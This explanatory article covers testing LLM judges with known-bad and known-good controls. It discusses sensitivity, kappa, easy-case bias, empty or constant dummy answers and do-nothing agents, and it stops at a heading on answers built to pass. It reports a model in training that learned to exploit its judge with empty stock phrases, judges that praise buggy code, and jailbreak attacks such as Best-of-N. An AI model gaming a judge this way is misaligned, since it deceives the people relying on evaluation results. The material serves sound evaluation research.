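# Testing whether an automated judge can catch errors: known-bad controls for AI evaluation

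## What a clean result from an automated judge shows

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores the output of another AI system. A developer gives it an answer, a summary or the record of an agent's work, with instructions on what counts as good. The method spread because human review is slow and costly, and because many tasks have no single right answer that a program could check for. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call the method the dominant paradigm for evaluating language models.

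A known-bad control is an item that contains a known error. The evaluator gives it to the judge to see whether the judge flags the error. Without such controls, if the judge finds nothing wrong, the evaluator cannot tell whether the work is good or the judge is unable to recognise bad work.

### The judge and its place in an evaluation

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025), following an earlier survey, describes a judge as a function. It takes the item to be judged, a criterion such as accuracy or safety, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two answers, and in some designs also an explanation or suggestions for improvement. The judge can be a single model, a jury of several models, or a model with a human in the loop.

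To count caught errors, an evaluator has to turn each of these forms into a flag. A fail verdict is already one. A score needs a cut-off, and a stricter cut-off catches more errors but also flags more good work. For a preference, the evaluator can pair the bad answer with a good one and count a flag whenever the judge picks the good one. Guessing at random would flag half the bad answers, so the catch rate should be compared with 50%, not zero. Some verdicts are unusable as returned. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models judged feedback on student programs, and about 9.7% of the judgments had missing or mismatched fields. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether to count such items as flagged, count them as passed or exclude them.

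The most familiar use of automated judges is scoring benchmarks. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of AI evaluation bodies, describes automated grading, often by an LLM, as increasingly central to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities. Judges also help decide what reaches users. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, notes that developers often gate tool-using agents on a judge's reading of the user's request and the agent's final reply. A third use is training, where the judge's verdict becomes a reward or feedback that shapes the next version of the model.

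A missed error does more harm in some of these positions than in others. On a benchmark it inflates a number, and at a release gate it lets a faulty system through. When a developer keeps whatever scores well, the process selects for errors that the judge misses. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested this on a small scale. One model wrote Python solutions in twelve batches of eight. Half of each solution's score came from unit tests and half from a judge running on Claude Opus 4.8, and the two best solutions seeded the next batch. On a task about merging overlapping intervals, 90 of 96 solutions in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored highly while failing a hidden set of tests. The winning program merged the intervals (1, 2) and (3, 4), which do not touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. Two of the four tasks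 showed no such failures because the generator wrote correct code from the first round, so there were no errors for the judge to miss.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and the empty column

Every judged item falls into one of four cells:

| | The item is bad | The item is good |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | caught error | false alarm |
| **Judge passes it** | missed error | correct pass |

Sensitivity is the share of bad items that the judge flags, or caught errors divided by the left-hand column's total. The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that the judge flags, or false alarms divided by the right-hand column's total. Specificity is one minus the false-alarm rate. These definitions treat an error as the thing to detect, like the disease in a medical test. Much of the literature on judges instead treats "correct" as the positive class, so a published "true negative rate"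 is often sensitivity as defined here.

Suppose two automated judges evaluate 200 outputs that experts have checked and found good. One judge reads each output carefully, and the other is broken and returns "pass" for every output. Both return 200 passes and no flags. This result on material believed to be good is the clean baseline. Both judges have a false-alarm rate of 0 out of 200, but their sensitivity is undefined (0/0) because the set contains no outputs known to be bad, which leaves the left-hand column of the table empty. Adding 20,000 more good outputs would not change that.

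Now the evaluator adds 50 known-bad controls. The careful judge flags 45 of them, a sensitivity of 90%, and the broken judge flags none, a sensitivity of 0%. The evaluator can now tell the two judges apart.

In ordinary use nobody knows in advance whether the outputs are good, which makes matters worse. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that a judge which calls everything correct gives a raw score of 100% regardless of the true accuracy. Their general expression for the raw score, turned round so that errors are the positive class, reads:

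share flagged = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Prevalence is the share of items that are actually bad. If the judge raises no false alarms, the second term is zero, and a flagged share of zero can mean that either prevalence or sensitivity is zero, but we can't tell which from that result alone.

The judges that people actually use fall between the careful judge and the broken one, and how much a clean result shows depends on their sensitivity. Suppose 5 of 200 outputs are bad, and the judge raises no false alarms and catches each error independently. At a sensitivity of 90%, the chance that it misses all five is 0.1 to the fifth power, or one in 100,000. At 25%, the chance is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24%, so a clean result from the weaker judge would not be surprising even with five errors present. Independence is also a generous assumption, because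 if all five errors are of a kind that the judge never notices, a clean result is certain.

The 25% sensitivity figure is based on an experiment by Jain and colleagues. They collected feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts marked the feedback from six of those models as valid or invalid, and the researchers compared these marks with the verdicts of 14 LLM judges. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback, the highest false-alarm rate of the group. The experiment covers one task, and newer models have since replaced the ones it used, so its rates are weak evidence of how a judge built today would perform. Gozel's interval task shows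 only that a much newer judge can still praise a bug.

The way the weakness stayed hidden carries over better. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepts 96% of the valid items and catches 25% of the invalid ones agrees with the experts about 91% of the time. A judge that passes everything would agree with them 92.5% of the time. This illustrates Norman and colleagues' complaint that developers validate judges by exact-match agreement with reference labels, a measure that doesn't correct for chance and overstates a judge's ability to tell good from bad.

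NAAIMES recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. This is the right way to learn how a judge behaves on typical material, but if 7.5% of outputs are bad, a representative sample of 100 contains only seven or eight bad ones, too few to say much about the judge's sensitivity. Collecting more is laborious. Jain and colleagues estimate that annotating the feedback of five models took 200 person-hours, and by their counts they found 330 invalid items among roughly 5,000. With known-bad controls, evaluators add bad outputs deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up.

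### Precedents in software, laboratories and drug trials

Programmers have the same trouble with test suites. As Gozel puts it, "A suite that passes everything looks exactly like a correct system." The classic remedy is mutation testing, which *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed. *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing* (Cummings, 2019) summarises the proposal as a way to evaluate the health of a test suite. The tester makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, and runs the suite on every copy. If a copy still passes, the suite has missed the change. The mutation score is the share of altered copies that the suite catches. It is the direct precursor of a judge's sensitivity on planted errors.

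DeMillo and his co-authors also gave a reason to plant small artificial faults. They observed that tests which uncover simple errors are often effective at uncovering much more complex ones, and called this the coupling effect. Their observation was about tests of programs. An automated judge that detects a swapped digit may still miss a bad argument, so anyone who borrows the method has to show that the effect holds for their judge.

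Evaluators have begun to borrow mutation testing. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) applies it to judges that review class diagrams, which show a program's components and how they relate. It plants controlled defects in the diagrams, measures how well six combinations of model and prompt detect them, and tests whether the resulting comparison agrees with one based on manual checking. Gozel used the idea on the hidden test suite behind the interval experiment, writing sixteen deliberately broken programs and running the suite on each. The suite caught fifteen. It missed the sixteenth, which reordered the caller's own list, because the one check for that fault used a list that was already in order. The exercise also exposed a gap in how the suite tested error handling on another task, which Gozel then closed. The controls thus measured the suite's sensitivity and showed where it needed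 work.

Laboratories run controls alongside the real samples. A technician testing patients for a virus includes a sample known to contain viral material. If that sample comes back negative, the technician throws out the whole run, including every patient's negative result. The positive control checks that day's reagents and machine, which last year's validation of the method cannot do. An automated judge could be checked the same way, with a few known-bad items in every batch, since a new model version or an edited prompt can change its behaviour.

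Drug regulators have worked out the logic most fully. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of the international ICH E10 guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Assay sensitivity matters most when a trial finds no difference. If a new drug performs as well as an established one, both may have worked, or neither may have worked in that trial. In depression, anxiety and several other conditions, effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials.

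The guideline's remedy is a trial with three groups, one on the new drug, one on a placebo and one on a drug already known to work. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect, so it counts against the new drug if it does not beat the placebo too. The trial cannot answer the question if even the established drug does no better than the placebo. The guideline applies the same reasoning to safety, which is even closer to the situation of an AI judge. Investigators who want to conclude that a drug does not cause a certain side effect must know that they would have seen it, so they should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause it.

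It also warns that researchers have much less incentive to run a careful trial when they hope to show no difference than when they hope to show one, because sloppiness tends to hide differences. An AI developer who hopes for a report of no problems likewise has less incentive to be careful, because a judge that misses errors makes that report more likely.

### The judge that flags everything

A test of a judge needs both good and bad items, just as the three-group trial needs both its placebo and its established drug. A judge that flags everything will catch every planted error, giving it perfect sensitivity.

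Mohammadi found a judge that flagged nearly everything. The test used 400 recorded runs of a simulated customer-support agent, 300 with a single planted fault and 100 without. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model told to check every step, flagged 397 of the 400, for a sensitivity of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 100%. A larger model with the same task, Qwen 2.5 14B, flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones. Ranking the two by sensitivity alone would put Llama first, even though its flags are useless for telling faulty runs from clean ones.

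The problem was not visible in the small model's F1 score either, a common summary statistic that combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. The score was 0.852, about what a judge would get by flagging everything when three quarters of the items are bad. The model's detailed output did not look like noise, since it named the faulty step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs that it flagged. It could often locate a fault, but its decision to flag a run carried no information about whether the run was faulty. This could be seen only by including the clean runs, so an evaluator has to report the rates for both faulty and clean runs.

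### The order of work

A full test of a judge starts with the choice of cases, because a judge's accuracy on easy cases overstates its accuracy on hard ones. Next, the evaluator gives the judge an empty answer, or the same stock sentence in reply to every question. These tests take minutes to prepare, and a judge that accepts such answers needs to be fixed before anyone tests it on subtler errors. The evaluator then plants realistic errors in correct work and scores each faulty item against its original.

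The evaluator can use the measured sensitivity and false-alarm rate to correct the pass rate that the judge produces on real material. But these rates are averages, which can hide a type of error that the judge never catches, so the evaluator breaks down the misses by type before trying to fix the judge. The fix may be to show the judge more evidence, ask it to check each step, or give part of the job to a rule-based program. Any change produces a different judge, so the evaluator has to run the controls again before publishing the new judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate beside the clean result.

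## Choosing test cases: why easy ones overstate a judge's accuracy

An evaluator measures a judge's accuracy by running it on a validation set, a collection of items that experts have already labelled good or bad. Two problems with the set can make the judge look more accurate than it is. The set may contain so few bad items that the judge can miss most of them and still agree with the experts on almost every item. Or it may contain plenty of bad items that are so obvious that nearly any judge would catch them. Adding more bad items fixes only the first problem, so the evaluator has to check for each separately.

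### Too few bad items

Suppose experts label 200 outputs and find 10 of them bad. A judge flags 2 of the 10 and raises no false alarms. It agrees with the experts on 192 of the 200 outputs, or 96%, but its sensitivity is only 20%. A judge that passed everything would agree with the experts 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for luck. Norman and colleagues, who want evaluators to treat a chance-corrected figure of this kind as the headline number, give the formula:

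kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. The experts call 5% of the outputs bad and the judge flags 1%. By chance, both would call an output bad 0.05% of the time (0.05 × 0.01) and good 94.05% of the time (0.95 × 0.99), so chance agreement is 94.1%. Kappa is the agreement above chance (0.019) divided by the most that was possible (0.059), or about 0.32. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the judge that passes everything.

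Kappa gives a better warning than raw agreement, but it doesn't replace sensitivity. Suppose another judge flags nine of the ten bad outputs and 29 of the 190 good ones. It agrees with the experts only 85% of the time and misses one error in ten, yet its kappa is 0.32, the same as that of the judge that misses eight in ten. Kappa also depends on the proportion of bad outputs in the set. The judge with 20% sensitivity, with its error rates unchanged, would get a kappa of 0.20 on a set of 100 bad and 100 good outputs.

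Published gaps between raw agreement and kappa also need careful reading. Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points across 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences between pairs of answers. A judge with 85% agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were used about equally often, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure excludes pairs that humans called ties, and this probably accounts for most of the remaining gap.

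The student-program experiment by Jain and colleagues shows the effect of this shortage on real errors. Fourteen models each wrote feedback on the programs, and the same 14 then judged all of it, including their own. The instructions told each judge to identify the student's mistakes and compare the program with a corrected version before classifying each line of feedback. Even so, most judges missed over three quarters of the invalid feedback. The 91% agreement worked out earlier for a typical judge in this experiment corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.24. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the team's own summary, describes such a judge as essentially rubber-stamping everything.

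The researchers tested several remedies by using each one to estimate what share of a model's feedback was valid, then comparing the estimate with the experts' figure. The worst single judge was off by 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, largely because so many verdicts were missing or malformed. Repairing most of those verdicts reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. A minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four of the 14 judges reject it, reduced it to 2.8 points. The best method was a regression that estimates each judge's error rates from feedback experts have already marked, then uses those rates to correct the estimate for a new model. With marked feedback from five models, its largest error was 1.2 points.

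These methods improve estimates of the overall pass rate but do much less to catch individual errors. The minority veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote. The regression catches no more errors than the judges did. It also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model's output, though Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these rates may vary with the difficulty of the problem.

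### Bad items that are too obvious

In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described how a diagnostic test can look better in a study than in a clinic. The study may compare patients with advanced disease to healthy volunteers, whereas a clinic's patients include people with early disease and people with other conditions that resemble it. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. The equivalent for automated judges is easy-case bias, where validation cases that are easier than those in actual use overstate a judge's accuracy.

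Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant errors and 30% of subtle ones. Two evaluators each test it on 1,000 errors:

| Validation set | Blatant errors caught | Subtle errors caught | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in ten errors are blatant | 855 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 88.5% |
| One in five errors is blatant | 190 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 43% |

The judge is the same in both rows. If the errors in real use look like those in the second row, an evaluator who validated the judge on the first row would expect it to miss about one error in nine, but it would miss more than half. Adding more errors of the first row's mix would only make the 88.5% more precise. A test set full of plainly good outputs also understates the judge's false-alarm rate.

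In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) describes an early version of a test set on which judges from one model family matched the correct scores almost perfectly and "left no error to study". Zhu then made the set harder. Each short answer to a science question came with a checklist of ten points, and where a point was missing, the answer usually contained a sentence about something adjacent on the same topic. On this version, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing points as present but rejected only 0.1% of the points that were there.

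*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to build hard cases with objectively correct answers. The researchers reasoned that a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They took difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding from existing tests that come with a way to check the answer. They had GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, answer each question several times. They kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and paired the two. Since the same model wrote both, a judge could not rely on differences in style. A second model checked the grading so that correct answers in an unexpected format were not counted as wrong. This left 350 pairs.

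Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and contradictory choices counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a more elaborate one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did best, with 80.9% at its highest effort setting. Tan and colleagues compare these scores with a 50% line for random guessing. That line fits a judge that guesses once per pair and sticks to its guess, but a judge that guessed again after the swap would score 25%, so GPT-4o did better than the comparison suggests. Under the same scoring rule, GPT-4o reached 91.0% on an easier set of ordinary pairs that test whether an answer follows its instructions.

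Those scores are now out of date. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeBench, leaving out ties. In September, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reported 93.1% for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, showing each pair once and counting invalid replies as errors. It reported 87.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, nine points below the spring figure, so scores from different protocols shouldn't be ranked together.

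For the strongest judges, then, this once-hard set has become fairly easy. Its errors come from GPT-4o, and how hard an error is to catch depends on which model made it. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all five judges they compared scored lower, and Claude's own score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. To find out how well its judge will do on a current model's work, a team needs test cases that contain that kind of model's mistakes.

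JudgeBench still separates cheaper judges from the best ones. Li and colleagues tested JEV, a fast commercial judge that returns a verdict and probabilities but no explanation. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark of paired answers, JEV and GPT-6 Astra tied at 92.5%. On JudgeBench, JEV scored 78.6%, 14.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. A team that validated only on RewardBench could have chosen JEV for its price without seeing this gap.

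Li and colleagues also located the gap between JEV and GPT-6 by sorting 4,850 items from three benchmarks by difficulty. They measured difficulty by counting how many of 13 other judges got an item wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 scored 99.7%. JEV trailed by 13.1 points where three to five judges were wrong, and by 15.3 where six to nine were. Both scored 9.6% where at least ten were wrong, although many of those items have questionable labels. An average over all 4,850 items obscures the gap in the middle of this range because about two thirds of them are items that all 13 judges got right.

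JEV tended to fall behind GPT-6 on items where the judge has to work something out. Both judges scored 99% or more on pairs of programs whose bugs are visible in the text, but JEV trailed by 21.4 points on contest programs, where the judge must trace what the code does. On another benchmark, JEV was also less accurate when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one, falling from 85.4% to 76.6%, while GPT-6's accuracy barely changed.

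### Judges that meet a different kind of text

Judging can also become much harder when the text is unlike anything in the judge's validation set. Safety researchers use judges to count how often an attack gets a model to produce harmful text. They typically validate those judges on a fixed set of ordinary model replies, on which the judges agree closely with humans. But attacks can produce garbled or unusual text, and each target model has its own style.

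*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four safety judges under these conditions. Humans labelled 6,642 replies from four open-weight models, which were given 100 harmful requests using five methods. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, many judges performed close to random guessing. The judge that comes with HarmBench, the source of the requests, was right on 45% of one model's replies to plain requests and 58% of another's. Moving the cut-off would not have helped. On one model's output, one judge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for guessing.

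This result is narrower than the title suggests because of how the researchers picked replies for labelling. To save labour, they first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, on all the replies and sent humans only the ones it flagged as harmful. Every harmless reply in the data was therefore one that StrongREJECT had misclassified, and the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, were gone. This selection probably explains much of the poor performance, since accuracy was low even on replies to requests that involved no attack. The near-chance figures describe only these hard cases, and they cannot show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

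Hard cases like these do matter for ranking attacks, however. An attack called Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, and an attack usually counts as successful if the judge flags even one reply. A judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless reply in a thousand would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of the judge's flags that humans had confirmed, Best-of-N went from the best attack to the worst in one of their comparisons.

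*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers a set of 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, averaging 70% accuracy. Researchers can use it to compare attacks with less noise. But anyone who validates a judge on those 41 requests and then uses it on the other 59 will overestimate its accuracy, because the 41 were chosen for being easy to judge.

### Consistency is not correctness

Asking a judge the same question again or comparing it with other judges avoids the expense of expert labels. Repeats can reveal noise, since a judge that gives conflicting answers to the same question must be wrong at least once. But a judge that makes the same mistake every time will look perfectly reliable, as will a broken one that always returns "pass".

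Of the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most consistent, with a score of 0.992 out of 1. But its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.289, the third lowest of 21. Part of its consistency came from favouring one of the two answer positions, which it chose 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time.

Agreement between judges is similarly unreliable when they share blind spots. In the Singapore experiment, all 14 judges missed 26% of the invalid feedback (a caption in the same paper gives 29%). If each judge had independently caught 25% of the errors, all 14 would have missed fewer than 2%. Even if each had caught only 15%, all 14 would have missed about 10%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* likewise found types of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. On replies that every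 other judge had got wrong, a judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

A unanimous miss can also mean that the label is wrong. Li and colleagues had a person recheck 26 items from a factuality benchmark, all of which both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged. The evidence did not support the label on 24 of them. A person has to check the item to tell whether the judges or the label is wrong, because the judges agree with each other in both cases.

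A high average can hide disagreement on the questions that matter most. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had judges compare pairs of answers on 87 qualities. Even when two judges preferred different answers overall, they agreed on 85.9% of these comparisons. On factual accuracy, agreement was only 64.2%.

More elaborate reliability statistics have the same limitation if they don't use correct labels. Zhu computed KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, 4.72% of which were wrong, and 0.5231 for verdicts with no errors. In Zhu's simulations with the error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

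### Sampling, sorting and reporting by difficulty

The evaluator should start with a random sample of the work the judge will score in practice, from the same systems and tasks, including the output of attacks if the judge will score those. Experts then label the sample. No automated judge should choose which items the experts see, because the set would then leave out errors that the judge misses. If the sample contains too few bad items, the evaluator can plant subtle errors in correct work.

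Next, the evaluator sorts the items by difficulty without using the judge under test, since otherwise that judge's own misses would determine which items count as hard. One way is to count how many other judges fail each item, as Li and colleagues do. Experts can also mark whether an error can be seen by reading the answer or only found by working through the problem. A person should recheck the items that nearly every judge gets wrong before adding them to the hardest level, because wrong labels are concentrated among those items.

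For each level, the evaluator reports the number of bad items, the number the judge caught, and the false-alarm rate on the good items. A single overall sensitivity is meaningful only if it weights the levels by how often errors at each level occur in real use. If nobody knows those proportions, it is better to report only the results for each level.

A perfect score on an easy level is weak evidence of how the judge will do on a harder one. In one of Li and colleagues' easy controls, every LLM judge approved all 108 replies, except for one model that gave three invalid responses. All 108 were correct, so a judge that approves everything would have done just as well. If a judge also catches every bad item at the hardest level, the evaluator needs harder items to find out where the judge starts to fail.

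## First tests: empty, constant, duplicate and adversarial answers

Some test items need no expert labels because the right verdict is certain in advance. For example, an empty answer to a history question is wrong whatever the question. An evaluator can send a judge hundreds of such items in an afternoon and count how many it flags.

| Item | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict suggests |
|---|---|---|
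| Empty or blank answer | Flag | The judge is grading something other than the answer, or the software turns missing text into a pass |
| Same word for every question | Flag | The judge does not check that the answer addresses the question |
| Question repeated back | Flag | The judge rewards text on the right topic |
| Agent that does nothing | Fail | The success check counts an untouched system as a finished task |
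| Two identical answers | Tie | The judge favours a position, or picks a winner whenever it is asked for one |
| Reference answer, copied exactly | Pass | The judge raises false alarms even on perfect work |

The last row is a known-good control, which catches a judge that flags everything. The evaluator also has to remove cases where the supposedly bad answer is correct, since "yes" is the right answer to some questions and a few tasks call for no action. If the judge may not declare a tie, neither choice between two identical answers is wrong, but the evaluator can still count how often the judge picks the first.

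### Empty and constant answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) ran several of these tests on judges then available. They used 400 trivia questions with short reference answers, a task on which human graders almost always agree. Each judge had to reply "correct" or "incorrect". They then replaced the real answers with dummies: "Yes" every time, "Sure" every time, the question repeated back, or a reference answer copied exactly.

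The judges mostly rejected answers that just repeated the question, but some accepted "Yes" and "Sure". Llama 2 70B accepted a significant number of dummy answers, even though its agreement with humans on real answers was fairly high (0.69 on Scott's pi, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa). Some judges also rejected answers copied from the reference. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge given an irrelevant word may grade the correct reference answer instead, but they did not test this explanation.

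A year later, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same weakness by accident. They were training a model with rewards from a judge, Qwen2.5 72B, which compared each answer with a reference solution. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (word fragments). It had stopped solving the problems and wrote only stock phrases that introduce a solution, but the judge kept rewarding them.

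The researchers then tested a range of judges on ten answers with no content, including a blank space, punctuation marks and stock openings in four languages. They used five sets of questions, mostly on mathematics and general reasoning. Each of these answers that a judge accepts is a missed error, so the judge's sensitivity on these items is 100% minus the figures below.

| Judge | Dummies accepted, average | Dummies accepted, worst combination of dummy and question set | Agreement with humans on real answers (kappa) |
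|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |

Qwen2.5 72B agreed with humans better than the smaller Qwen2.5 model did, but it accepted five times as many dummy answers. The agreement figures could not have shown this because they come from 500 answers by a model that was attempting the problems, and such a model rarely submits a blank space. A judge receives that kind of answer only when something upstream breaks or when a model in training has started to exploit the judge.

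The rates also depend on the task. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space on 0.0% of one general set of questions and on 57.7% of a set of high-school mathematics problems. A clean result on someone else's benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will behave on a team's own tasks, and the test is easy enough to repeat on those tasks.

Changing the prompt can greatly raise or lower the rate at which a judge accepts dummy answers. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5 7B reason step by step and took a majority vote of five verdicts, its acceptance rate on grade-school arithmetic rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the answer and the reference, cut Qwen2.5 72B's rate on the same problems from 87.6% to zero. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs to see the question.

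Retraining was more reliable. The researchers took the first sentence from each of 20,000 model-written solutions, which usually announces a solution without giving any of it, and labelled it as wrong. They added these examples to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting 7B judge accepted 0.1% of dummies on average, and its kappa with humans was 0.90. None of the ten test dummies appeared in the training data, so the judge had not just memorised phrases to reject.

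All of these judges are old by now, and their rates are no forecast for a current model.

### Agents that do nothing

An agent's work often ends in a changed system, such as an updated database, so the equivalent of an empty answer is an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried one on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The do-nothing agent passed 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o had scored 35%.

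The idle agent scored 38% because the benchmark included deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, reads the rules and refuses. The benchmark checked only that the database had not changed, so an agent that did nothing also passed. Some benchmarks measure reliability by requiring an agent to succeed on every one of several attempts, but the idle agent's score stays at 38% regardless of the number of attempts.

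τ-bench uses a program for this check, but an LLM judge can make the same mistake. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, some questions have no answer and the expected reply is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the LLM judge accepted an empty reply to these. An agent that searched and found nothing would then get the same credit as one that crashed.

It is better to report scores on possible and impossible tasks separately, and to credit a refusal only if the agent states the reason. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would be wrong, because a working agent can fail an impossible task by changing something it shouldn't. The checklist that Zhu and colleagues propose for benchmark developers includes publishing the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, so that readers can see how much of a reported score requires any ability.

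The checklist also includes the opposite control, an automatic solver that completes every task correctly and should always pass. This control is useful when the environment can change. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks, which the researchers found lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. A stored solution that starts failing would reveal such a fault without anyone inspecting the agent's work.

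### Two identical answers

A light sensor produces a small current even in complete darkness, which engineers call dark current. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a judge's preference between two identical answers. In the first experiment, each judge made 120 comparisons and could declare a tie. Forty comparisons were between two empty answers, 40 between two answers containing only blank spaces, and 40 between two copies of the same ordinary text.

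| Judge | Winner picked, ordinary text | Winner picked, blank inputs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 40 | 80 of 80 | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 of 40 | 0 of 80 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 of 40 | 0 of 80 | 0% |

Llama was right on every pair of ordinary texts and wrong on every blank pair. Its combined figure of 66.7% is misleading because it suggests a judge that picks winners at random two times in three. The figure is 66.7% only because two thirds of the comparisons were blank, and it would have been 50% if the researchers had used equal numbers of blank and ordinary pairs.

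The two kinds of input also test different situations. The ordinary texts resemble what the judge will compare in use. The blank ones show what happens when both systems produce nothing, which may be rare but would give one of them an undeserved win. The 80 blank failures are weaker evidence than 80 failures on different prompts would be, because the researchers repeated the same prompt within each type of blank input. In an expanded version of the paper, Usami and colleagues count the two kinds of input separately.

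That version also adds newer judges and natural material. One of the judges, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, compared identical answers on 102 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark of better and worse answers, and picked a winner twice. Even if a judge made no errors on 102 items, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.9%, at 95% confidence.

This first run can also expose faults in the software around the judge. A small model, Devstral Small 2, returned 612 verdicts, and the program that read them rejected 211 because the model had wrapped them in extra formatting. The researchers kept the invalid verdicts in the record and drew no conclusion about how well the model judges.

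A judge that always declares a tie would pass the identical-answer test. Usami and colleagues therefore compare each good answer with a copy of itself and with a worse answer. Two Qwen judges fully passed the identical-answer test, but when told to pick a winner only if the difference was material, both fell short of the study's standard for choosing the better answer. In a larger run with 485 items, one judge met the overall standard on both parts, but under the same instruction it chose the better answer only 37.7% of the time on tasks that test precise instruction-following.

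Identical answers are also the easiest ties to recognize. In the first experiment, the researchers wrote 60 pairs of answers that covered the same required points in different words, and showed each pair in both orders. Qwen2.5 14B, which had made no errors on identical answers, picked a winner in 99.2% of these comparisons. In 53% of the pairs it chose the same position both times, so its preferred answer changed when the order did. In 45% it chose the same answer in both orders.

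Qwen2.5 32B did better, picking a winner 25.8% of the time. A stricter instruction to declare ties reduced this to zero. But when one answer did cover one more point than the other, the judge now chose it only 50% of the time, down from 94%, and every lost case became a tie. With a gap of five points, it still chose correctly every time. The instruction had raised the judge's threshold for picking a winner without improving its ability to detect small differences.

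### Answers built to pass

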